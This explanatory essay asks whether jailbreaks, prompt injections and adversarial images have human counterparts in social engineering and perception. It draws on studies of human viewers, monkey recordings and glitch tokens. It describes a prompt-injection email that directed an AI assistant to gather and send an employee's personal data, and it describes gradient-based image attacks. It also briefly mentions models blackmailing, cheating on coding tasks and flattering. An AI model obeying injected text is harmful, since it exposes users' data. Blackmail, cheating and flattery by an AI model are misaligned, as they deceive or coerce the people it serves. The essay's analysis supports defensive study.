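# Do jailbreaks and adversarial inputs have human counterparts? Machine exploits compared with social engineering and cognitive bias

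## The dispute, and what would count as a human counterpart

People often attack AI systems with text. They rephrase a request that the system has refused, present it as part of a story, claim to be someone they are not, or add a string of unintelligible characters. Con artists use several of these methods on people, though not the last, and researchers disagree about how similar the two kinds of attack are.

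Two ordinary cases show what is at issue. In the first, someone asks a chatbot for information that its developer trained it to withhold, and it refuses. The person rewords the request slightly, and the chatbot answers in full. In the second, an impostor phones an employee in an accounts department and claims to be the chief executive. He says that he is travelling, a deal is about to close, and the money has to go out within the hour, so the employee sends it.

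The way someone presented a request led both the chatbot and the employee to do something they were not supposed to do. It is less clear whether the same thing happened in both cases.

### Terms, and how a model learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, chunks that are often only part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. A model with only this training will continue a dangerous text about as readily as a harmless one.

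The developer later trains the model to refuse, using examples that pair harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. Then people or other models grade its replies, and the training process makes replies like the high-graded ones more likely. Systems that read email and web pages need further training, because strangers write that text. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes work on getting models to distinguish instructions they should trust from those they should not, and a program of automated attacks that supplies new material for this training. All of this training produces a tendency learned from examples, rather than a list of forbidden requests, and that tendency may fail on a request that looks unlike the examples.

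A jailbreak is an input that a user, acting as the attacker, gives a language model to get it to do what its developer trained it to refuse, as the rephrased question did. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. "Adversarial example" is a broader term for an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a system makes a mistake. Much of the research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers.

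Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring people into handing over access, money or help. The pretext is the false story that makes a harmful request look legitimate (here, the deal about to close).

### The two positions

One camp takes the machine failures as a sign that AI systems are alien. An image classifier may label thousands of photographs correctly, and so appear to have the concept of a dog, then give an absurd label to an altered picture that looks unchanged to any person. On this view, somebody who had the concept would not make that error, so the system must have learned something else, which agrees with the human concept on ordinary pictures but not on others. Since people cannot see the features the system relies on, they cannot predict where the two will differ. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, holds a view of this kind and treats adversarial inputs as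 a main sign of "alien concepts". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, cite a wider range of oddities. On their book's website, under the heading *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they write that AIs "appear to be psychologically alien", and they mention conversations between models that decay into gibberish.

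The opposing argument is that people have adversarial examples of their own, and that it would be surprising if they did not. On this view, human values developed under a fairly narrow range of conditions and may give sensible answers only there. Outside that range, there are situations where a person's judgment is close to random, and another party could deliberately seek out some of them. A philosophical argument can be extremely persuasive and wrong, a game can be so compelling that its players wish they could stop, and a charity can do everything that makes a donor feel helpful while helping almost nobody.

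A good objection is that people can also stop and think, and slow reasoning catches many bad snap judgments. But slow reasoning sometimes errs in the same direction as the snap judgment, and a determined manipulator will target both. A second doubt seems more serious to me...

grant that people behave badly on some inputs, and it is still unclear what follows, since nobody repairs a gullible clerk the way an engineer repairs a faulty classifier.

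On the human side of the dispute, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer Yudkowsky and Soares directly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They call the behaviours that the two cite as evidence of alien drives, among them blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery, "distinctly human, not alien". On jailbreaks, they argue instead that a model's reaction to a bizarre prompt reveals little about future superintelligent systems, because there is no reason to expect an adversary to pick those systems' inputs. They do not claim that the reaction looks human. Whether or not their argument holds for superintelligence, it does not hold for the AI agents now reading people's email, whose inputs strangers pick every day.

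So the camps are partly addressing different questions, and both can be right. The alien argument is based on particular inputs that don't work on people, while the human argument requires only that some inputs do. A reader asked Krueger whether the machine failures come from alien concepts or merely from differences in how the systems take in sensory data. He called it a good point and said he knew of no research that framed the question that way.

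### Input, technique and cause

It is fair to call a human exploit a counterpart of a machine exploit if the two match in input, technique or cause, as long as one says which.

The inputs match if the same picture or message misleads both the person and the model. The techniques match if an attacker can use the same method on both, even when the wording has to change. For example, an attacker might falsely claim authority in a phone call to a clerk and in a line of text to a chatbot. The causes match if the method succeeds on both for the same reason. This is by far the hardest to establish, because two systems can give the same wrong answer for unrelated reasons.

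An attack described in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a different result on each test. The attack, which outside security researchers reported to the company in 2025, was an email that read like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring, with a few dull tasks to complete. Text further down told the recipient's AI assistant that it was fully authorized to collect an employee's personal details and submit them to a supposed compliance system. When the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails, the attack worked 50% of the time.

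The technique is plainly one that works on people. Fraudsters send staff the same mixture of plausible context, tedious administration and permission that nobody gave. The input is probably not shared, since the passage that did the damage addressed a piece of software, and an employee who read that far might wonder why a colleague was writing to it. (OpenAI reports no trial on employees, so this is a guess.)

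Whether a deceived employee and a deceived model fail for the same reason depends on how finely one describes the cause. Both accept a claim of authority without checking it, but the details differ. The model receives its user's request and a stranger's email as tokens in one sequence, and has to rely on training to treat the first as an order and the second as information, whereas an employee who misjudges the sender of an email still knows that it is an email. The two failures may nevertheless be linked through training. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, attributes the success of persuasive prompts to training on human dialogue, from which models pick up patterns of social influence that an attacker can exploit. If so, a model gives way to authority or urgency because it learned from a record of people giving way to them. This plausible hypothesis would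 make the human weakness the source of the model's, but it would not make the two mechanisms alike.

OpenAI does not need to settle any of this to justify protecting AI agents much as companies protect human workers, because attackers use the same technique on both. It compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and whom some callers will lie to or threaten. Companies cap the refunds such a worker can give. Similarly, when OpenAI detects that information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, it has ChatGPT ask for confirmation or blocks the step.

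Some prompt injections fail even the technique test. According to OpenAI, early ones could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include direct instructions to visiting AI agents, and models often obeyed. A person would not obey a command just because it appeared in an encyclopedia. OpenAI says attackers turned to social engineering as models got better at ignoring direct instructions, which would mean that the exploits have become more like those used on people. But OpenAI is describing attacks on its own products, and it gives no counts.

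The compliance rate is the share of attempts in which the person or model does what the attacker asks. A trick could work on people and models for the same reasons but succeed in 1% of attempts on people and half of attempts on models. The 50% above has no human figure to compare it with, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT was more gullible than the staff of a human resources department.

### Whose mistake?

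*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that altered images swayed people who saw them for a fraction of a second. The paper defines an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, meaning a departure from the correct answer, which need not be the human one. It rejects the definition of an adversarial example as an input that a machine gets wrong and a person gets right, under which people could not have any. Its illustration is a program that judges whether numbers are prime. Arithmetic determines the right answer, and a person in a hurry will often get it wrong.

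They also reject the misconception that the alteration has to be invisible. In the best-known case, a change too slight to see makes a program mistake a panda for a gibbon. But anything that changes a person's answer has changed what the person perceives, so requiring invisibility would again rule out human examples by definition.

The correct answer is harder to define for pictures than for primes, because an altered photograph is no longer a photograph of anything real, and its true label is unclear. Elsayed and colleagues treat the label people gave the original image as correct, and keep the alterations small enough that a viewer with unlimited time would still give it. In effect, they compare a hurried viewer's answer with the one that viewer would give without time pressure. They concede that this rule doesn't work for anyone trying to fool people who have no time limit, which would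 require a better standard of truth than human labelling.

This also matters well beyond images. The wire transfer was a mistake because the employee would not have paid if they had known the facts. A jailbreak is a mistake by the developer's standard. Mistaken values are harder to define, because if there is no higher standard than a person's own values, it is hard to see how those values could be wrong. The natural answer is to apply the rule for images and ask what the person would endorse with more time and better information. That rule covers the game its players regret, but not a bad argument so persuasive that its victims would still endorse it after years of reflection. In such cases, the claim that people have adversarial examples becomes very difficult to test.

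### Fair comparison

Psychologist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), warns against reading too much into cases where a model falls for something and a person does not. He borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, a native English speaker who says "swimmed" still knows the verb.

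Psychologists who study infants and animals regularly rely on this distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at a floating object than at one resting on a surface, so the dropping may reflect poor motor control. Better tests can also suggest that a capacity is missing. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for it.

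Firestone wants the same care for machines, and he describes three ways to provide it. Experimenters can put human limits on the machine, for instance by passing its images through a model of the blurry human eye. They can also put machine limits on people. Image classifiers of the 2010s would confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". This seemed less bizarre after Zhou and Firestone had people choose from the same kind of fixed list of labels and found that they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Finally, experimenters can fit the task to people and machines separately. One study had found that human recognition drops abruptly when a crop of an image gets too small, while a machine's declines gradually, but the crops had been chosen by testing people. When another group chose crops by testing the machine, its accuracy dropped abruptly too.

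Firestone judged that one difference remained after all this. In work from 2018, nine image-recognition networks scored at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. That difference now looks less certain. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, reported that feedback connections, which earlier researchers had thought necessary for such visual reasoning, might not be.

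People also tend to judge machines against an inflated picture of human competence, a habit Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. For example, an alert employee who has just finished fraud training does not fairly represent the one who took a scammer's call.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the argument to language models. They cite a comparison in which people beat models at tracking grammar through nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When given a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Millière and Rathkopf also object to treating an unfamiliar mechanism as proof of incompetence, since a system that adds numbers by a general method that people don't use can still add.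 So an exploit may fail the test of cause without showing that the model understands less than a person does.

Comparisons of exploits need the same matching of conditions. The employee hears a voice, may know the chief executive slightly, and can call back. A chatbot in a laboratory test often gets one message and no way to check who wrote it. If the chatbot complies and the employee does not, the difference may come from the employee's extra information and ability to check. This matching doesn't help a security team, which has to worry about performance whatever the competence behind it.

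Jailbreaks are still hard to classify under this distinction. Millière and Rathkopf tie competence to generality, and a refusal that gives way when the wording changes is not very general. This suggests that the model learned how forbidden requests usually sound rather than what makes them harmful. But they also describe models in which one learned process interferes with another, so the habit of being helpful could be overriding a rule the model has learned. One way to tell these apart is to show the model the rephrased request and ask only whether it is harmful. The employee probably knew the rule, since he would almost certainly have said no if asked that morning whether to wire money to a voice on the phone.

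## Altered images and people who see them briefly

Pictures allow the most direct comparison of people and machines because an experimenter can give both the same file and ask for the same label, which isn't possible with a con artist's phone call. Researchers have also recorded brain cell activity in animals looking at altered pictures, which gives some evidence about causes.

### How a small change defeats a classifier

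The image classifiers in this research are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations with settings that are adjusted during training. A network receives a picture as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers. The network uses these numbers to compute a score for each label on a fixed list, and its answer is the label with the highest score.

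Each possible picture can be treated as a point on a map, where neighbouring points are pictures that differ only a little. Training divides the map into regions, one or more for each label, and the border between two regions is called a decision boundary. A photograph of a panda normally lies in a panda region. The attacker looks for a nearby point across a border.

To find one, the attacker uses the same quantity that training uses. This is the loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it doesn't. Training changes the network's settings to make the loss smaller. The attacker leaves the settings alone and changes the picture to make the loss larger:

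$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here *x* is the picture, *y* is its correct label, *δ* is the list of changes to the picture's numbers and *L* is the loss, which measures how wrong the network is. The attacker looks for the change no bigger than *ε* that makes the loss as large as possible. Without the limit, the attacker could swap in a photograph of a gibbon. To get one particular wrong answer, the attacker instead makes the loss for that answer as small as possible.

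Researchers measure the size of a change to an image in two main ways. One is the largest change to any single pixel value, usually given in brightness levels, of which there are 256. The other is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Turning one black pixel white gives an L2 norm of 1.73.

Small changes work because there are so many of them. Suppose that each of the 150,528 changes moves the gibbon score by one ten-thousandth. If they all push the same way, the score goes up by 15. If they push in random directions, they mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.04. So a network can tolerate a lot of random speckle and still fail on a change designed to fool it. Real networks do more than add, but *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks* lists their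 nearly linear behaviour as one of several explanations for adversarial examples. Another is that decision boundaries may curve sharply.

### Patterns that predict the label but escape notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the network's scores depended on such faint changes because the faint patterns are useful for classifying pictures. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it comes to rely on anything in the pictures that predicts the label, whether a tail or a fine texture that no person would notice.

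"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any calculation that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two labels, written +1 and −1, a feature *f* is useful if the average of *y·f(x)* is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the right answer. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture. The paper's theory concerns features that are useful but not robust, which help on ordinary pictures but can be made to point to the wrong answer by an attacker.

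To test the idea, they took a standard set of photographs with ten labels. They picked a new label for each photograph and altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it that label. To a person, the result looked like a carelessly labelled set. They then trained a new classifier on this set alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When they picked the new labels at random, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original set and 10% for guessing.

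In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so that, for example, every dog was labeled "cat". The visible shapes would then teach the new classifier to call dogs cats, which would lower its test score. It still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly. Only the faint patterns in the training set pointed to the right answers, so the same patterns must occur in ordinary photographs.

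The theory also explains why an image that fools one network often fools another with a different design. Networks that learn from similar pictures pick up similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by altered images made for another network.

This partly supports the view that the network's errors are alien. The network relies on real regularities in photographs, so its error is not a random malfunction, but a person who says "dog" is not referring to those regularities. It is harder to say whether the difference is in concepts or just in eyesight. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss the patterns because their vision is not sharp enough, and asks whether they would use the patterns in their judgments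 if they could see them.

The theory does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that use no predictive pattern, from which a classifier cannot learn anything general. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of network settings. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), however, argues that some patterns that look meaningless on their own are entangled with patterns that people recognise. If that is right, some altered pictures should affect people a little too.

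### A picture shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues looked for such an effect in people. They could not apply the formula directly, because it requires a network's internal settings and nobody has the equivalent for a brain. So they relied on transfer. An image that fools five networks at once is more likely to fool a sixth, and they treated the human viewer as one more network.

The researchers designed each alteration to work on ten networks at once. In front of each network they added a stage that imitates the eye, which sees sharply only near the centre of gaze. This stage blurred each part of the picture according to its distance from the centre, the picture's size on the screen and the viewer's distance from the screen. The blurring kept the alterations from depending on detail that the viewer's eye would lose. The alterations changed the brightness values by up to 32 levels,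 enough for a viewer to notice on a computer screen.

Thirty-eight people each sat 61 centimetres from a screen in a dim room and looked at a cross in the middle. A picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns, known as masks, for 20 milliseconds each. The viewer pressed one of two buttons to label the picture as a cat or dog, a spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage, depending on the session.

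The short exposure had two purposes. It made people slightly unreliable even on unaltered pictures, so a small effect would show up in their errors. It also left the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which greatly outnumber the forward ones in the visual cortex. The ten networks had no feedback connections, so brief viewing probably makes human vision more like theirs.

Any blotchy picture is harder to recognise, so extra errors alone would prove little. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed pictures with the alteration flipped upside down, so that the amount of change was the same but it no longer lined up with the picture. The flipped alteration changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

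In a better control, neither of the two answers on offer was correct. Viewers might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog", but could press only "cat" or "dog". Poor image quality therefore could not make them less accurate. If the alteration had no effect on them, they would choose "dog" half the time.

Viewers chose the targeted label more than half the time with all three pairs, most strongly with spiders and snakes. When a right answer was available, they made more errors on altered pictures than on clean ones or on the upside-down control, though for spiders and snakes the difference from the control was borderline (p = 0.05). The effect varied from person to person. With cats and dogs, 22 of the 35 viewers did worse on the altered pictures than on the control.

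The effect on people was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to describe the same experiment, since the teams overlap and the number of viewers matches for each pair of labels. It estimates that the alterations raised viewers' error rates by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. On two test networks not used to design the images, the alterations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

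There is much less evidence about what happens without the time limit. Elsayed and colleagues mostly invite readers to look at the pictures and confirm that the altered cat is still a cat. Their only measurement of long viewing is an email survey after the experiment, in which 13 participants looked at one picture of a spider that hurried viewers had often taken for a snake. Response times give a little more support, because on trials with no right answer, the alteration significantly affected people's faster responses but not the slowest third.

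If more time does remove the effect, the experiment cannot distinguish between two explanations. Feedback in the brain may correct the first impression, in which case adding feedback might protect machines too (whether longer thinking protects a language model is a separate question). Or people with unlimited time may still have weaknesses that images designed on networks without feedback do not exploit.

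### Subtle changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues saw a weakness in the brief-exposure result, because changes of 32 levels might have hidden the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, and the upside-down control would not have hidden them as much. When 50 people did the cat-and-dog task with no time limit, they got 13.5% of the altered pictures wrong and 8.9% of the controls. So some of the effect remained without a time limit, but some of it may have come from damage to the picture.

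They then showed each participant two versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. Because both versions came from the same photograph, its obvious content could not determine the choice. The changes ranged from 2 to 16 brightness levels, and nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments.

In the first of these, the photograph was of a cat, and the researchers altered one copy to look more cat-like to the networks and the other to look less so. People could have succeeded by picking the sharper picture. The next experiment used a photograph of something else, altering one copy towards "cat" and applying the mirror image of that alteration to the other. But the unmirrored alteration tends to distort the picture more visibly, and participants might have noticed that. The last experiment dealt with both problems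 by altering the two copies towards different labels, such as "cat" and "truck", and asking about each label in turn. Participants' choices changed with the question, so they were not simply responding to which copy looked worse. This made the task strange, since participants had to make choices such as which of two copies of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat.

In all three experiments, people's choices leaned the same way as the networks', by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. Larger changes had larger effects, but even changes of 2 levels had a measurable effect. At 2 levels in the last experiment, people picked the predicted picture on 52% of trials, while a network that had not helped to design the images picked it on 85.3%.

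These percentages understate the gap. If people guess whenever the alteration doesn't influence them, half of those guesses will match the prediction anyway. On that assumption, 52% means the alteration decided their answer on about 4% of trials, compared with about 71% for the network. Inattentive participants account for some of the difference, though Veerabadran and colleagues consider them a minor factor.

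The same paper gives some evidence about why the effect exists. The researchers compared convolutional networks, whose design borrows from the visual cortex, with self-attention networks, whose design engineers first developed for language. Alterations from both types influenced people. When participants chose directly between the two, they found the self-attention network's alterations more convincing, although its design is less brain-like. Those alterations tended to follow edges in the picture, and participants preferred pictures with more of this edge-following pattern. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistics of natural images, regardless of how each detects them.

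### Guessing the machine's label

Another way to look for common ground is to ask people to guess how a machine labelled an image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, did this with several kinds of image, including synthetic patterns that a network had confidently classified as "bagel" or "pinwheel". Participants did about equally well in a version that just asked them what each image was.

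With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants agreed with the machine "at above-chance rates". Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that this figure counts everyone who matched the machine on at least two of the 48 images, plus half of those who matched it on one. By that method, participants guessing at random would score about 45%. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on even half of the images.

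They calculated instead the share of images on which the average person gave the machine's answer:

| What people judged in Zhou and Firestone's experiments | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patterns: machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Synthetic patterns: machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Synthetic patterns: 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static: eight to match with a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
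| Altered handwritten digits: nine labels | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered patch: two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects: two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

People beat chance in every row, so the disagreement is about why. Dujmović and colleagues found that a few of the synthetic patterns plainly depict the thing the machine named, such as a chain-link fence, while others share a colour or curve with it. On 21 of the 48 patterns, people agreed with the machine no more often than chance. They attribute the overall agreement to people using superficial features to rule out implausible labels.

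To test this, they chose harder alternative labels for ten of the patterns. For an image with a glowing orange curve, which the network had labelled a volcano, people had to choose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. Agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. Some drop was inevitable, since the researchers picked the competing labels by eye to make the choice hard. But the network had picked "volcano" from a thousand labels with over 99% confidence, and the orange curve was evidently not enough for people to do the same.

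They also designed new static-like images that a network labelled confidently, but people could not match any of them to its label more often than chance. These images are the clearest failures of the input test, because people got nothing from pictures that the network labelled with confidence.

Zhou and Firestone had anticipated some of this. They doubted that anyone would see a gibbon in the famous altered panda, where the change is often too small to alter a pixel on a monitor. But they attributed this to the limits of human eyes and screens rather than to a difference in how people and networks classify objects. They also conjectured that if an alteration is visible and fools many networks that have human-level accuracy, people will tend to see a resemblance to the machine's label.

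Dujmović and colleagues tested something close to that, with 20 images on which ten networks agreed. People did much better than chance when the alternatives were random, as the conjecture would suggest, but slightly worse than chance when they were look-alikes. So the images somewhat resembled their labels, but not enough for people to identify them. The researchers also rejected eyesight as a general explanation, because some attacks change an object's colour or pose, and people see those changes clearly but ignore them.

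The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing, as a snakeskin shoe looks like a snake without anyone taking it for one. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot express this distinction. People who picked "bagel" for an orange blob were choosing the best label available, and probably none of them thought it was a bagel.

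### Recordings from a monkey

People's answers reveal little about whether the brain and the network go wrong for the same reason. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* *neural representations*, recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of a monkey, the last stage of the pathway with which primates recognise objects. They built a network that predicted how each of 21 recording sites would respond to a picture, and used it to design small changes that should make the response jump or drop. They showed the monkey the results for 100 milliseconds each, improved the network with the new recordings, and repeated this over six days. (This is the closest the image research comes to the feared stimulus tailored to one individual.)

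The sites were about ten times less sensitive to small changes than the units of an ordinary network. But they were slightly more sensitive than the units of networks given adversarial training, in which developers add altered images with their correct labels to the training set. The sites may be even more sensitive than measured, because the researchers had to work from an approximate model of each one.

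Some of the changes were tiny. At an L2 size of 1, people asked whether two pictures were identical were right 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. At a size of about 2.5, a site that normally responded weakly to dogs would respond to an altered dog as strongly as to pictures from the category it normally responded to most strongly.

Guo and colleagues found it paradoxical that primate vision seems so reliable when its parts are so fragile. They suggest that it may be less reliable than it seems, or that some later process may correct the errors. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, deny that there is a paradox. They argue that the brain represents an object's category across many neurons together, so changing the responses of a few need not mislead the animal, even if every neuron is fragile on its own.

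This objection seems right. The monkey only had to keep its gaze on the screen while the pictures went by. The experiment did not test what it saw, and Lonnqvist and colleagues only assume that the altered dogs did not fool it. So the recordings show that the components of both systems have a similar weakness, but not that this weakness leads to the same mistakes.

### When the picture itself changes

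Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to design image changes for human viewers, then asked the viewers what they saw. Lee and DiCarlo had also worked on the monkey recordings. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no mask afterwards, and chose one of nine animal categories.

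The effects were far larger than in any of the experiments above. With changes of L2 size 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Varying the exposure time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. The changes had to be roughly twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as a comparable network's.

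Changes designed using ordinary networks, however, did not move people towards the intended category. This fits the proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that an ordinary network depends partly on faint patterns, which attacks exploit. Adversarial training makes those patterns unreliable, so the network has to depend on larger features that people also use, and an attack has to change something people can see. The result is also consistent with the small effects that Veerabadran and colleagues found using networks without adversarial training, because a forced choice between two nearly identical pictures can detect an influence of a few percentage points that a nine-way naming task would miss.

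An L2 size of 30 may not be a small change. Spread evenly, it comes to about 20 brightness levels for each number in the picture. Guo and colleagues had objected that the 32-level limit in an earlier experiment by Elsayed and colleagues came to an L2 size of 48.7. They cited work showing that above an L2 size of about 20, anyone can change what people see by pasting in a picture of another object, without using a model of vision. The limit of 30 is also above that threshold.

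Gaziv and colleagues compared their method with blending in a photograph from the target category, which had no effect on people at these sizes. Their network is certainly much more effective than blending. However, a blend spreads the second picture thinly over the whole image, and pasting a small object into one corner could work better. Pasting cannot explain the results for the smallest changes in the side-by-side experiments, because those changes, at 2 levels, come to at most about 3.5 on this scale.

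It is also unclear whether these viewers were mistaken. If someone sees an altered image of a dog for 800 milliseconds and reports a crab, they may have made a mistake, or the changes may have made the image look like a crab. Under the standard of Elsayed and colleagues, researchers would have to let people look for as long as they like and then ask what they see. Without that test, the result shows that adversarial training can make a network very good at identifying which small changes affect people's perception, but not that those changes deceive them.

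### Nudged or fooled

An altered image fools people if it makes them believe it shows something it does not, and nudges them if it tips a choice they would otherwise have made more or less at random. This distinction matters a great deal for people, but it can't be drawn for classifiers, which always return their top label.

Most of the human effects here are slight shifts in judgement. People who thought one omelette slightly more cat-like than another did not believe it was a cat, and when Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single altered pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. The brief-exposure experiment comes nearest to fooling people. Some viewers reported a dog when the picture showed a cat, and the controls make it unlikely that blotchiness was the only reason. But those viewers had only 63 milliseconds and had to pick one of two animals, so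 some who pressed "dog" may have been guessing.

Judged by input, then, altered images have a weak human counterpart. An image designed to work across many networks can push people's judgments in the same direction as the networks', but only by a few percentage points. Many other images that fool networks have no effect on people. The technique carries over somewhat better, since a designer can use a network as a stand-in for a person when searching for small changes that affect human judgment. This works best when the network has gone through adversarial training.

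The evidence that the errors share a cause is more mixed. People and networks both seem to learn subtle regularities from the pictures they see, so both can respond to a change that imitates them. Their errors have that source in common, but people and networks weigh the regularities very differently. In an ordinary photograph, a person judges by the obvious shapes, while a network can give the faint patterns more weight. It is still unknown whether feedback, richer experience or something else keeps people's judgment accurate.

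The size of the gap between people and networks depends on the networks tested. All of these experiments on people used networks that only classify pictures, not the multimodal models that now read photographs and screenshots for AI agents. Veerabadran and colleagues cite findings that classifiers become harder to fool as their training sets grow, so a figure such as 85.3% may not describe current systems. The figures for people should stay accurate for longer, although they too depend on which networks were used to design the images.

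A small effect could still matter if it reached enough people. Both Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues worry that somebody might alter a politician's photograph to make the face seem more or less trustworthy. A shift of two percentage points would be useless to a thief with a single target but quite valuable in a close election. Neither team tested whether an alteration can change how trustworthy a face seems, which is very different from making an omelette look slightly more like a cat.

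## Token strings and Go positions that defeat machines but not people

An odd username, a line of gibberish and a ring of stones on a Go board have each made a capable AI system fail badly. Unlike some altered pictures, which also slightly sway people's judgments, these inputs don't affect people. These failures are the best evidence for the view that AI systems are alien. The Go case is the hardest to explain away, because the program that failed plays far better than any person.

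### Tokens that training left out

Before training a language model, the developer builds its vocabulary of tokens by running a separate program, called a tokenizer, over a large sample of text. The tokenizer starts from single characters, joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new piece, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in several pieces. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

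The model looks up each token in a table of number lists and computes with those numbers, not with the token's letters. The lists start out random. Whenever a token appears in the training text, training adjusts its list to improve the model's predictions, and after many appearances the list for "dog" reflects how people use the word. If a token never appears, its list stays close to meaningless.

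This can happen when a developer builds the vocabulary from one collection of text and trains the model on another. Commenters on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, the 2023 post that made the problem famous, traced several of the strangest tokens to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards one post at a time. The software developer Simon Willison noted that one of these tokens probably refers to the forum's top poster, with 163,477 posts. The commenters guessed that such usernames were frequent enough in the tokenizer's sample to get their own tokens, and that OpenAI then filtered the posts out of the training text because they contained little except numbers.

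In the post *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe finding a few peculiar tokens by accident. They were sorting a model's tokens into groups with similar meanings, and the same strings kept turning up near the centres of the groups. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat one of these strings, the username "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

They then prompted a GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and it repeated the vast majority. A second check with ChatGPT left 374 tokens, about 241 of which were fragments of familiar words. Given the last few letters of "physics", for example, ChatGPT wrote the whole word. The other 133 or so had much odder effects. The GPT-3 model responded that it couldn't hear, repeated a different word, spelled out something unrelated or insulted the user ("You're a jerk"). Some answers changed between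 attempts even at the setting that should always produce the same answer.

Researchers now understand the cause fairly well. A model learns to repeat words by practicing on its training text, and it had no practice with these tokens. It had also learned never to write them, because they never came next in that text. One commenter compared this to having an extra eye that faces the inside of your skull and sends no signal until a researcher shines a bright light on your skin.

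The comparison also suggests why people don't have glitch tokens. People learn words from the same experience that teaches them what the words mean, so their vocabulary contains no words they have never heard or read. Someone who sees an unfamiliar username can sound it out. The closest human case may be people who gain their sight after years of blindness and at first struggle to recognise objects by eye, but they can still say that they don't recognise what they see.

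Krueger's reader asked whether machine failures come from alien concepts or from differences in how systems take in data. Glitch tokens look like a clear case of the latter. The model has no concept of the username, alien or otherwise, because the table holds no useful information about it. Glitch tokens are also of little use to an attacker, who can make the model misbehave with them but can't choose how.

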